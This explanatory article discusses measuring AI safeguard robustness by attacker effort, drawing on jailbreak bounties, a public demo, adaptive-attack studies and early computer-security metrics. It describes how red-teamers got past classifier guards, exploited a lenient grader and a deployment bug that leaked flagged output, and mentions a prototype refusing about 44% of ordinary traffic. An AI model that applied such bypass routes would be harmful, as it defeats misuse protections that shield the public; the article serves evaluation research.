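# Time and effort to the first successful jailbreak as a measure of robustness

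## What it means to measure robustness by effort

Time to first jailbreak measures how well an AI model's safeguards resist people who try to get around them. Testers count the hours, attempts, days or dollars that attackers used before their first success, or in total if they never succeeded. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers want them to withhold certain kinds of help, such as help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a hospital's network. A safeguard is any mechanism that stops such help. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn the request down. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to help anyway.

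Some jailbreaks are worth much more to an attacker than others. Getting a chatbot to say something vile once does little more than embarrass its maker. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at Britain's AI Security Institute, likens it to "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains why developers such as Anthropic worry most about this kind. An amateur attempting a long technical process needs many detailed answers and can't tell a wrong one from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use. Because "vast majority" isn't a number, each test of a system has to set its own threshold for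 what counts as universal.

Some developers defend against universal jailbreaks with a classifier guard, a set of separate models that monitor the conversation and block what looks harmful. In the design by Sharma and colleagues, one classifier screens the user's input. A second scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it, and can stop the reply partway through. The attacker then has to get past both classifiers as well as the model's own training.

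A red-teamer is a person who attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Some red-teamers are salaried. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team simulating attacks on AI systems. Others respond to a bug bounty, which is an open or semi-open offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find and report. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $15,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak. A campaign is a bounded period in which red-teamers attack one system under stated rules, and a break is a result that meets the campaign's criterion of success.

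### What a success rate leaves out

Most published tests of safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of a set of attacks that succeed against the model, rather than the effort a successful attack takes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) traces this rate to earlier work on fooling neural networks and says it became the principal measure of how effective a jailbreak is. The test takes few resources, and anyone can repeat the same attacks on later models.

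Suppose a safeguard stops 990 of 1,000 known jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate is 1%, but that is an average over a fixed list, and a person can adapt after each refusal by changing something and trying again. She only needs the best attack she can find, whether or not it is on the list, and once one strategy works, she can use it for everything else she wants to ask. A 1% success rate doesn't rule out her finding that strategy within an hour.

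Real figures have the same gap. The improved classifiers of Sharma and colleagues blocked over 95% of a set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods that their training had not covered, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. That is a large gain. It also leaves up to about 284 attempts that got through, and the percentage alone can't tell anybody whether those were scattered flukes or the beginnings of something that a patient person could build on. (The team did look, and found that no single way of transforming the requests got answers to all ten of its target questions.)

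*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how far reported attack success rates can fall below those of an adaptive attacker. It tested 12 published defences, most with reported rates near zero, using attacks that adapt to each defence. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12, and one jailbreak defence failed in every case tested. Two other defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of prompt injections, a related kind of attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time.

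Reporting the adaptive success rate helps, but that rate depends on how hard the attacker tried. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against three defences for which Nasr and colleagues had reached between 71% and 96%. Differences in models and test tasks may explain part of the gap. The strength of the attack probably explains some of it too, and a percentage alone doesn't show how strong the attack was.

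Even plain repetition moves the number. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt (*p*) has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts (*K*), with no improvement in the attack. They also tested Llama 2-7B, an older open model, on 50 harmful requests in plain words. The model refused all 50 when each was asked once. When each was asked 100 times in the same words, half of the requests produced at least one reply that an automated judge scored as a success. A different judge, which only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, put the figure at 100%, partly because incoherent replies contain no refusal phrases either. The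 choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else does. For one attack method, the two judges gave average success rates of 2.7% and 96%.

Trying different versions of an attack raises the chance of a jailbreak, as repeating the same attack does. Many attacks have several versions, and an attacker has no reason to stop at one, but a paper usually reports only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the best single version with all the tested versions together, and finds that together they succeed on 18 to 33 percentage points more of the harmful prompts.

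Nasr and colleagues would not conclude that testers should measure effort. They follow a tradition in security research that grants the attacker ample resources, and they say they aim to learn whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. That is a sound question for someone choosing between research ideas, but it no longer helps to compare deployed models, because so far the answer has been the same for each. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. It also records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, which a yes-or-no test would not have shown.

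### Effort in place of operating time

The idea of measuring an attacker's effort long predates chatbots. It comes from an attempt to borrow from reliability engineering, which measures a machine by the probability that it runs without failure for a given length of time. Computer security in the early 1990s had no comparable measure, only grades, such as the levels of the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", which reflected the protections that designers had built into a system. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) pointed out that a higher grade doesn't guarantee that a system resists attack better in use, and set out to measure that resistance directly.

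They looked for a security counterpart to each term used in reliability. A system failure became a security breach. The usage environment, meaning the conditions that determine which inputs a system receives, became the population of attackers and their behaviour, together with ordinary use. Operating time was the hardest term to match. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so its hours of operation are no evidence of strength. They proposed replacing operating time with the attacker's effort. Effort could sometimes be measured by the attacker's time alone, but more often it would combine money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and it would include hours spent practising on another system.

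With that substitution the mathematics carries over. Let *E* be the effort needed for the next breach. The survival function

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

is the probability that the system is still unbroken after effort *e*. If *R*(100 hours) = 0.8, there is a four-in-five chance that the system outlasts the first 100 hours of attack. The hazard, *h*(*e*) = *f*(*e*)/*R*(*e*), where *f* is the probability density of *E*, is roughly the chance of a first break in the next small unit of effort, given none so far.

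Engineers often assume that the hazard for software failures is constant. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this holds for attackers. An attacker tries her most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as she works through them. But she also learns about the system from each failure, so the hazard should rise. The two effects may cancel out, and the paper leaves that question to experiment. It also leaves open whether *R*(*e*) ever reaches zero, that is, whether unlimited effort is certain to succeed.

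Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments to see how one might measure effort and reward in practice. *Security intrusion process* (1997) reports on undergraduates who attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. It hypothesises that attackers go through a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and a phase of inventing new ones, with little chance of success in the first except by luck. If that is right, the hazard is not constant, and an hour of a beginner's first day is not equivalent to an hour of a practised attacker's second week.

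### Event, clock and population

The measured effort to break an AI safeguard depends on what counts as a break, what the testers counted as effort, and who attacked and with what access. A change in any of these can change the figure, even if the safeguard stays the same.

The time to a first jailbreak can depend more on what counts as a jailbreak than on which model is attacked. Davies, who calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", says that his team needed something like five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and more like ten minutes on other harmful requests to the same model. The criterion for a universal jailbreak also has to specify how many requests it must work on and how good the answers must be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a strategy as universal when it works on more than 75% of the test requests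 in at least one domain. Anthropic used ten target questions in its first campaign and eight in a later one, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), and counted an answer as successful if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

Hours are the most common unit of effort, but some papers use others. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the strategies tried, so if the fourth is the first to work, the time to first jailbreak is four. Timm and colleagues measure cost in dollars, and estimate that their random search finds a universal jailbreak for about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, since a script can send thousands of attempts in an hour and a person who spends most of the hour thinking may send five.

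Timm and colleagues provide an unusually clean comparison of attacker populations, because they kept the models and the criterion the same and changed only who assembled the attacks. Of 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a stock of known components, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Of 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from the same stock, 385 (77%) were. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and about 46%. Attacker populations also differ in their access to the model. Jailbreaking is harder for an attacker who can only type into a chat window than for one who knows how the safeguards work. Someone who can alter the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, may simply be able to remove the guardrails, as Davies notes.

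Press coverage can omit these details. The Star reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That could mean six hours of one person's work or six hours of elapsed time for a whole team, and "hacking tips" could mean a single answer or a strategy that works on nearly every request. The figure is informative only when compared with others that the same team produced in the same way.

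The clock causes the most confusion when many people attack at once, and an invented example helps here. A company invites 100 red-teamers to attack a new safeguard. Each works six hours a day. At the end of the fifth day the log stands at 3,000 hours and nobody has a break. A few minutes into the sixth day one participant, Ana, submits a strategy that meets the criterion. The company can now publish any of these sentences, and each is true:

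- Red-teamers spent 3,000 hours in total without a break.
- The finder needed 30 hours.
- The safeguard held for five days.

The 3,000 hours are the exposure, the total effort that everybody directed at the system, successful or not. The 30 hours are Ana's discovery time. The five days are calendar time, which depends on the work schedule. If everyone had worked two hours a day instead of six and made the same progress per hour, the safeguard would have lasted fifteen days, but the other two figures would have been the same. If the company had invited only Ana and nine others, she would still have needed 30 hours over five days, but the exposure would have been 300 hours. If the company had closed the campaign on the fifth evening, it could have reported only the 3,000 hours and the five days, and no outsider could have known that a break was minutes away. Statisticians call this right-censoring,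 which means the observers know only that the event had not happened by the time they stopped watching.

A reader who sees only the first sentence may well conclude that an attacker needs 3,000 hours, or 500 days at six hours a day, but Ana succeeded in five days. The second sentence misleads in the other direction if readers take it to mean that a jailbreak takes 30 hours, since the other 99 people spent 30 hours each and found none.

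## How the hours, attempts and days are counted

The company in the invented example knew that each of its red-teamers worked six hours a day. The organisers of a real bounty usually don't know how long participants work, because participants work at home and keep their own hours. The organisers see only the queries, each with a timestamp and an account. Any figure in hours is therefore an estimate, and two reasonable methods can give very different totals for the same campaign.

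### From query logs to hours

Anthropic's first classifier bounty, a two-month campaign that ended without a universal jailbreak, is a good place to see how such an estimate works, because Sharma and colleagues set out their method in an appendix. They cut time into intervals of equal length *d*, which they call buckets. A person counts as active in a bucket if she sent at least one query during it. If participant *i* was active in *n*ᵢ buckets, the estimated total is

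T̂ = *d* × (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + …).

Suppose someone sends queries at minutes 0, 3, 14 and 31 of a session. With 5-minute buckets, the queries at minutes 0 and 3 share a bucket and the other two have one each, so the session counts as 15 minutes. With 15-minute buckets, the first three queries share a bucket and the session counts as 30 minutes. With 30-minute buckets, the queries still fall into two buckets, but the session counts as 60 minutes, four times the estimate that 5-minute buckets give for the same log.

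Where the buckets start also matters. If 30-minute buckets start on the hour and the half-hour and this session begins at 9:29, the four queries touch three buckets and count as 90 minutes. Such differences should mostly average out over thousands of buckets, but the effect of *d* doesn't, so the choice of *d* needs some evidence.

The evidence came from a survey in which 69 participants reported, partway through the campaign, how many hours they had worked. The researchers took the same people's queries up to that point and looked for the bucket length that brought the estimated total closest to the reported total. Respondents got $50 each and were explicitly told that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported.

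The fitted bucket length averaged 0.82. The plot gives no unit, but the totals are in hours, so this is presumably 0.82 hours, or about 49 minutes. The bucket is presumably so long, even though a single query can fill it, because respondents also counted the time they spent reading, thinking and drafting between queries. The long bucket corrects for this work, which the log doesn't record, but only in the group's total. It can be badly wrong for any one person. Someone who thinks hard for 50 minutes before each query gets the same credit as someone who spends 30 seconds on one query every hour.

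The researchers used a bootstrap to test how much the estimate depended on who happened to reply. They drew 100,000 random samples from the 69 respondents, with repeats allowed, and for each one refitted *d* and recalculated the campaign's total. The mean total was 4,720 hours, with a standard deviation of 604. The bucket length varied by about 28% of its mean, but the total varied by only about 13%, because there are fewer active buckets to count when each one is longer.

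If those 100,000 totals were roughly bell-shaped, 90% of them would lie between about 3,700 and 5,700 hours. The paper reports a much wider interval, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, because of a check on the method. The researchers split the 69 respondents at random, fitted the buckets on 45 of them, and used the buckets to predict the total hours that the other 24 had reported. They repeated this with 1,000 different splits. To contain the reported total 90% of the time, the interval had to run from the 0.05th percentile of the bootstrap totals to the 99.95th, a range that should in theory have contained it 99.9% of the time. The bucket model therefore fits people less well than the plain bootstrap suggests, and the wider interval allows for that. It may allow too much, since individual differences average out less among 24 people than among everyone in the campaign.

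The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the lower end of this interval, rounded down. This is the cautious choice because, when a campaign produces no successful jailbreak, more hours make a stronger claim of robustness. The best single estimate is almost 50% higher.

The interval doesn't account for errors that all the respondents share, because the check treats the reported hours as correct. The paper warns that relying on self-reports may lead to systematic overestimation. If everybody had overstated their hours by a quarter, the fitted buckets would be too long and the whole interval would be about a quarter too high. The corrected lower end would be about 2,600 hours, which is below the headline figure. The method also assumes that the other participants worked in the same rhythm as the 69 respondents, and that the 69 kept to that rhythm after they answered the survey.

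Scripts could also cause errors, because the method assumes that a person is working whenever queries arrive. The researchers tested this by excluding queries sent through the programming interface at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate. The mean changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3%, which suggests that fast scripts had little effect. The test would miss a slower script, such as one that sends one query a minute all night, and the method would count those hours as human work.

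### Five-minute buckets

*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that its later campaign spent 1,736 hours red-teaming the final version of the system. According to a footnote, the estimate follows the 2025 method "but with 5-minute buckets", so the figure is less directly comparable with the earlier one than it looks. The footnote gives no reason for the change and no uncertainty interval.

If the fitted bucket in the first campaign really was about 49 minutes (0.82 hours), the campaign's 4,720 hours come to about 5,760 active buckets. Each of those contained at least one active 5-minute bucket and at most about ten, so a recount in 5-minute buckets would give between about 480 and 4,720 hours. That is between about a quarter of the later campaign's 1,736 hours and nearly three times as much, though neither extreme is likely. Because the two campaigns counted hours differently, comparing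 4,720 with 1,736 doesn't show that the newer system faced much less testing.

The two totals probably also measure different things. A bucket fitted to reported hours includes some time spent thinking away from the model, while a 5-minute bucket includes almost none. The newer figure is therefore closer to time spent at the keyboard, which makes it the more conservative estimate of total effort.

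### Whose effort goes into the total

Organisers also have to decide which people to count, and their choice can change the totals considerably. In Anthropic's public demo of February 2025, anyone could try for a week to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post on the results reports about 3,700 hours of red-teaming and more than 300,000 chats, but those figures cover only the 339 people who got past at least one question. A footnote gives totals of over 10,000 hours and more than 800,000 chats for all 13,960 users.

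Anthropic says it applied the filter to see how the system did against people with jailbreaking experience, and the average times suggest that the filter did separate two kinds of user. The 339 spent about 11 hours each. The other 13,621 users spent at least 6,300 hours between them, or a little under half an hour each if the total for all users was only just above 10,000 hours. Many of them must have been curious people who typed a few messages and left, and hours spent that way test the system less than the same number of hours of determined attack.

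Still, the filter selects people by their results. Someone who worked seriously for 20 hours and got past nothing adds no hours to the smaller total, although exposure is supposed to include failed effort like hers. Leaving out that effort makes a system look easier to break per hour than it was, so Anthropic's choice made its own product look weaker. Both totals also run to the end of the demo. Participants first cleared all eight questions on the sixth day, so some of the hours came after the first success, and neither total is a time to first break.

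The bounties filtered participants by how often the classifiers blocked them. In the first campaign, Anthropic invited 405 people and called 183 of them active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. For buckets, by contrast, a single query is enough to count as active. Anthropic's post attributes the 3,000 hours to these 183 people, while the appendix describes an estimate for the whole program. The difference is probably small. If the other 222 people had sent one query each, they would have added about 180 hours, at 49 minutes each.

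The query totals in *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead include only users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries. This was meant to leave out people who might have joined the bounty to use the model for free. The paper doesn't say whether the same filter applied to the 1,736 hours.

Both rules are sensible ways to exclude people who aren't trying to jailbreak the system, but they can classify the same person differently. A red-teamer who sends 1,000 queries and gets 40 refusals is an active participant under the first campaign's rule, but the later paper's rule excludes all her queries because her refusal rate of 4% is below the 5% threshold. A low refusal rate can mean that she has no harmful aim, or that she is good at avoiding the classifiers, in which case she may be the attacker it is most important to count. Whether someone meets the threshold also depends on the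 system under test. If a new classifier flags less than the old one, the same behaviour can put a person below 5% instead of above it, so the total number of queries counted can fall without any drop in effort.

### Logs, recollections, queries and the calendar

Besides logged hours, campaigns report the development time that participants record themselves, the number of queries, and the number of days that a system resisted jailbreaking. These measures can give very different impressions of the same effort. In a hypothetical example, a red-teamer named Ben plans on paper for two hours on Monday. He then spends an hour at the keyboard and sends a query every ten minutes, six in all. At 10 p.m. he starts a script that sends 20 queries a minute, goes to bed, and lets it run until 1 a.m. On Tuesday he spends an hour reading the results.

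| Clock | Ben's total | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged hours (5-minute buckets) | 3.5 hours | Planning, reading, and half of the hour at the keyboard |
| Self-reported time | 4 hours, if he remembers well | The three hours that the script ran |
| Queries | 3,606 | All of the thinking, and which queries he wrote by hand |
| Calendar days | 2 days | How long he worked, and how many others were working |

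The totals from the log and from Ben's account are close, but they don't confirm each other, because only half an hour is counted in both. The rest of the logged time is the script running while he slept, and the log has no record of the other time he reports. If the organisers filter out fast traffic, his logged total drops to 30 minutes.

Offline work can be a large share of the total effort. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), from a neighbouring field, lists the hours testers spent on each activity as they tried to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Of 283 hours, 98 went on strategy and planning. The testers made 93 identifications, at 3.0 hours each with planning included and 2.0 without it. The figure falls to 1.6 if only the hours spent on the one successful line of attack are counted. These proportions can't be assumed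 to hold for jailbreaking, but leaving out planning and dead ends can cut the apparent effort per success nearly in half.

One way to capture thinking time is to record people as they work. The materials for *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a comparison of ways to find security flaws in a Java application, include an assignment for each team member to record three hours of exploratory testing on video, commenting aloud about once a minute on what they were trying. Such a recording helps distinguish time spent thinking from time spent on a break. This is practical for a class but hardly practical for hundreds of strangers over two months, and it would still miss ideas that came to people outside the recorded sessions.

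*Constitutional Classifiers++* gets its discovery times from participants, who submitted each jailbreak with their own estimate of how long it had taken to develop. In the later campaigns, they also had to document how they had developed it. The one serious vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours by this measure. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1,736 hours, which were counted in 5-minute buckets, so it doesn't show that the finder did less than 2% of the work. Counted the same way, the finder's 30 hours might come to 25 or to 8, depending on how much of the time went into queries.

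Self-reported times also depend on when the person decides the clock started. She may count from her first query or from the evening she began reading about the system. If she adapted something she had worked out against another model last year, she may or may not count those hours. Development times also exist only for people who submitted something. The survey in Anthropic's first bounty avoided this last problem, because participants were asked for their hours whether or not they had found a jailbreak.

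None of the four measures counts past experience. Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to include hours of practice on other systems, but no bounty does that. The omission matters more when campaigns are repeated. For the later tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic reused four of the eight target questions from the earlier tests and gave red-teamers the previous questions and the grading criteria. A returning participant could start with months of relevant knowledge while her recorded effort started at zero. A short discovery time in a later campaign might therefore reflect a weaker safeguard or a better-prepared attacker.

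The server counts queries exactly, so the 2026 paper bases its main measure on them. It reports serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries so that it can compare campaigns of different sizes. But a conversation that builds up over 20 messages is 20 queries, while the person typing would see it as one attempt. *Helpful to a Fault*, which counts whole strategies, would also count it as one. The word "attempt" in a report can mean a single query or a whole conversation like this one, and the numbers may differ by a factor of 20 or more.

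Automation also makes the number of attempts a poorer measure of effort. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. That pace is hard to sustain while writing new prompts and reading the replies, so scripts or simple repetition probably produced a good share of the total. Price affects the count as well. In the later campaigns, Anthropic replaced limited credits with free access to the model, which left participants little reason to limit their queries. Participants can therefore double their queries without having a new idea, which halves the rate of vulnerabilities per thousand queries if the number found stays the same.

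Hours have the opposite weakness, because an hour counts the same however good the tools are. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks, and an hour with such help may accomplish as much as several without it. The testers of the search dataset reported their machine effort separately, as 591 million tokens processed by Google's Gemini models alongside the 283 human hours. Jailbreak campaigns could do the same. Automated tests sometimes report dollars, which can at least be used to add human and machine costs together.

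Calendar time also needs no estimating, but it is the poorest guide to how much work took place. The demo's 3,700 hours over seven days come to about 530 hours a day, and the bounty's 4,720 hours over roughly 60 days come to about 80. One day of the demo therefore involved as much work as nearly a week of the bounty, if the two estimates are comparable. That is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the demo's hours. Days within a campaign also differ. The demo opened on 3 February with no cash prize, and Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on 5 February, so the five days for which the system held include two with no prize on offer. Calendar time is even less informative now that Anthropic runs its bounty as an ongoing program, in which participants can submit reports at any time. "No universal jailbreak in six months" could mean that dozens of people worked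 hard throughout or that almost nobody tried.

A day of testing also differs from a day of real misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. Its hypothetical developer looks for new jailbreaks every 24 hours and trains the model to resist them. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak might make only a few useful queries before the patch, because they spend most of the day on other parts of the project. A red-teamer with a prepared set of requests can complete them all in an afternoon. In the test, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after a red-teamer has completed *N* requests, whichever comes first, where *N* is the most requests a real user could benefit from in a day. If *N* were 20 and the red-teamer completed 20 requests in an hour, the test would count that hour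 as a day.

A rougher scale avoids some of the false precision. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, rates "discoverability", or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero, so raters don't need to know whether the finder spent 27 hours or 33. But a jailbreak also gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if it took an afternoon to find. The rating therefore reflects how soon other people might have the technique, and it can rise if someone posts the technique online, even though the finder's hours haven't changed.

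## What the classifier-guarded bounties reported

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty that asked researchers to attack a safeguard before its release. Its earlier bounty had paid them for flaws in models that were already public. About 800 people applied. Anthropic used its Claude 3 Opus model to score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak language models before. Of the 405 invited, 183 became active.

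Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet while input and output classifiers guarded it. Sharma and colleagues described the design to them and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bounty offered the full $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to all ten, and less for strategies that worked on fewer.

An automated grader judged whether an answer had half the detail of one from a version of the model without safeguards. It used a checklist of key information that the researchers had drawn from the unguarded model's answers. For most of the campaign, participants could revise each report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

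### No universal jailbreak in two months

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions, so the campaign has no break on record. The researchers analysed 85 reports after setting aside 28 that were invalid, off the subject or superseded. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. Four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the participants as a group got passing answers to all ten. Anthropic paid out $95,000, of which almost $3,000 went to people who answered the survey about their hours. The remaining $92,000 or so, about as much as six full prizes, presumably went to reports that fell short.

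Requiring an attack to work on all ten questions is a strict test for a "vast majority". In its 2026 paper, Anthropic counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it works on six of eight questions, or 75%. An attack would need to work on eight of ten questions to reach that share. The nine best reports each passed on seven, eight or nine questions, so the first bounty may have produced between zero and nine high-risk vulnerabilities by the later standard.

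Sharma and colleagues argue that the half-detail test was too generous. When they read the high-scoring reports, they found many answers that earned points on the checklist without enough context for anyone to act on them. They concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. When they required answers to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six with all their reports combined.

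That is a serious point in the prototype's favour, but the payment rules weaken it. Participants earned the money for a question once their answer had half the detail of an unguarded answer, so they had no financial reason to look for a more detailed one. The researchers list this as a limitation of their test. They also acknowledge that the grader had trouble telling harmless knowledge from useful instructions and could err in both directions, so it may have missed some harmful answers.

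They also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker. They modeled a weapons project as a series of *N* independent steps and, based on the best participant's six out of ten, assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. In a simplified version where only detailed answers help, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers call the model illustrative. Its weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent and equally hard, since some bounty questions were much easier than others. An attacker who needs only the easy ones will do far better than 0.6%, and one who needs the hardest may do worse. The choice of questions therefore strongly affects the result, and Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

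### The break that Anthropic excluded

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. The system should have cut off a reply as soon as the output classifier flagged it, but participants could receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words. Anthropic didn't count the report, because the classifier had flagged the harmful content and the software around it had failed to stop the reply.

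That distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, who gets the same text whether the classifier misses it or the software ignores the classifier's warning. If the question is how long the whole system held out, a report that passed on all ten questions because of this mistake was a break, and the campaign's result should be a time to first break rather than "no break".

The exclusion makes more sense if the question is how well the classifiers work, as it is for someone deciding whether to adopt them. Sharma and colleagues were testing a method that Anthropic could use with many models, and a software mistake in one test deployment is weak evidence about that method. Such a mistake may also be much easier to fix than a gap in what a classifier can recognise.

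Someone deciding whether to release a product can't disregard jailbreaks caused by implementation mistakes, because the next version may have a different mistake. This wasn't an isolated problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists among its lessons that infrastructure bugs found during development and red-teaming can create effective jailbreaks, and that implementation errors can make even perfect classifiers ineffective.

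Reporting separate results for the classifiers and the whole system would have been more informative. The classifiers had no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, and the whole system had one apparent universal jailbreak after some smaller number of hours. Outsiders can't work out that number, because the footnote about the flaw leaves out when the report arrived.

### A prototype too restrictive to deploy

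A model that refused every request would survive any amount of red-teaming, and the prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they put robustness first and that the resulting refusal rate was impractical. The "over 3,000 hours" in their abstract therefore refers to a safeguard that Anthropic could not have deployed to its customers.

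The researchers then built an improved version that refused far less. To compare the two, they ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the model. Even with no safeguards, the model gave passing answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to about 14%, and the prototype's two classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The improved classifiers reduced it further and wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

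This comparison can't show that the improved version would also have survived the bounty, because the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype. None had a chance to study the new classifiers and adapt, so testing the improved version against adapted attacks required another campaign.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic's week-long public demo presumably used the improved design, since both focused on chemical weapons. The demo presented its eight questions as levels, and participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer had passed. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

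For five days, nobody passed all eight questions. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Valen Tagliabue was the first. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, was the first to use what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. Tagliabue and the remaining participant got detailed answers to all eight questions, but neither used a strategy that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had advertised.

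The number of breaks, and in some cases the date of the first, depends on which of these achievements counts:

| Criterion for a break | Participants who met it | First met |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first question | 339 | Not reported |
| Passed the seventh question | 6 | Not reported |
| Passed all eight questions | 4 | Sixth day |
| Passed all eight with a universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | Sixth or seventh day |
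| Passed all eight with a clearly universal jailbreak | 1 | Sixth or seventh day |

Someone who accepts seven answers out of eight as a "vast majority" could count up to six breaks, the first possibly before the sixth day. Anthropic's strictest count for the same safeguard and the same week of attacks is one.

All four participants got the eight answers, but whether they used one strategy or several matters when an attacker has many more questions to ask. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours to develop and almost no time to reuse, while separate attacks take five hours per question. Eight questions would take about 30 hours with the universal jailbreak and 40 with separate attacks, while 100 questions would take about 30 and 500. The timings from an eight-question contest can't show that gap, so the organisers have to judge from the method itself whether it would keep working.

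The grader added some uncertainty to the results. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Participants usually resubmitted. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of successful participants stayed at four. These errors probably didn't change the result much, but a measure of the first break is unusually sensitive to them, because a single wrongly failed submission can delay the recorded break.

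Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. Participants could find out from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to see whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

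The grader's feedback probably did make the task much easier, especially for people with no scientific training. An attacker with relevant expertise would need the feedback less. The value of monitoring depends on whether Anthropic notices the attack. Contest participants had every reason to reveal a success and collect the prize, while a real attacker would keep quiet. Real attackers may also have far more than a week. Anthropic's reasons are sound within these limits, but we can't use them to calculate how long a real attack would take from the contest's five days.

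The two campaigns don't establish that the system lost its robustness when Anthropic made it usable. The stricter prototype had no accepted universal jailbreak in two months, and the system in the demo had one within a week. But the demo also had thousands of participants instead of 183, readily available grading, eight questions instead of ten, and one type of weapon instead of four. Any of these differences could have made a success more likely, and the campaigns don't show how much each contributed.

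Anthropic has since made the two-month bounty and the demo harder to tell apart. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 paper, reports that participants in "a bug bounty program" found one universal jailbreak. That fits the demo, which offered its prizes through the bounty platform HackerOne, but not the 2025 paper's account of the two-month bounty. A reader who knew only this summary might think the earlier claim of no universal jailbreak was wrong.

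### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

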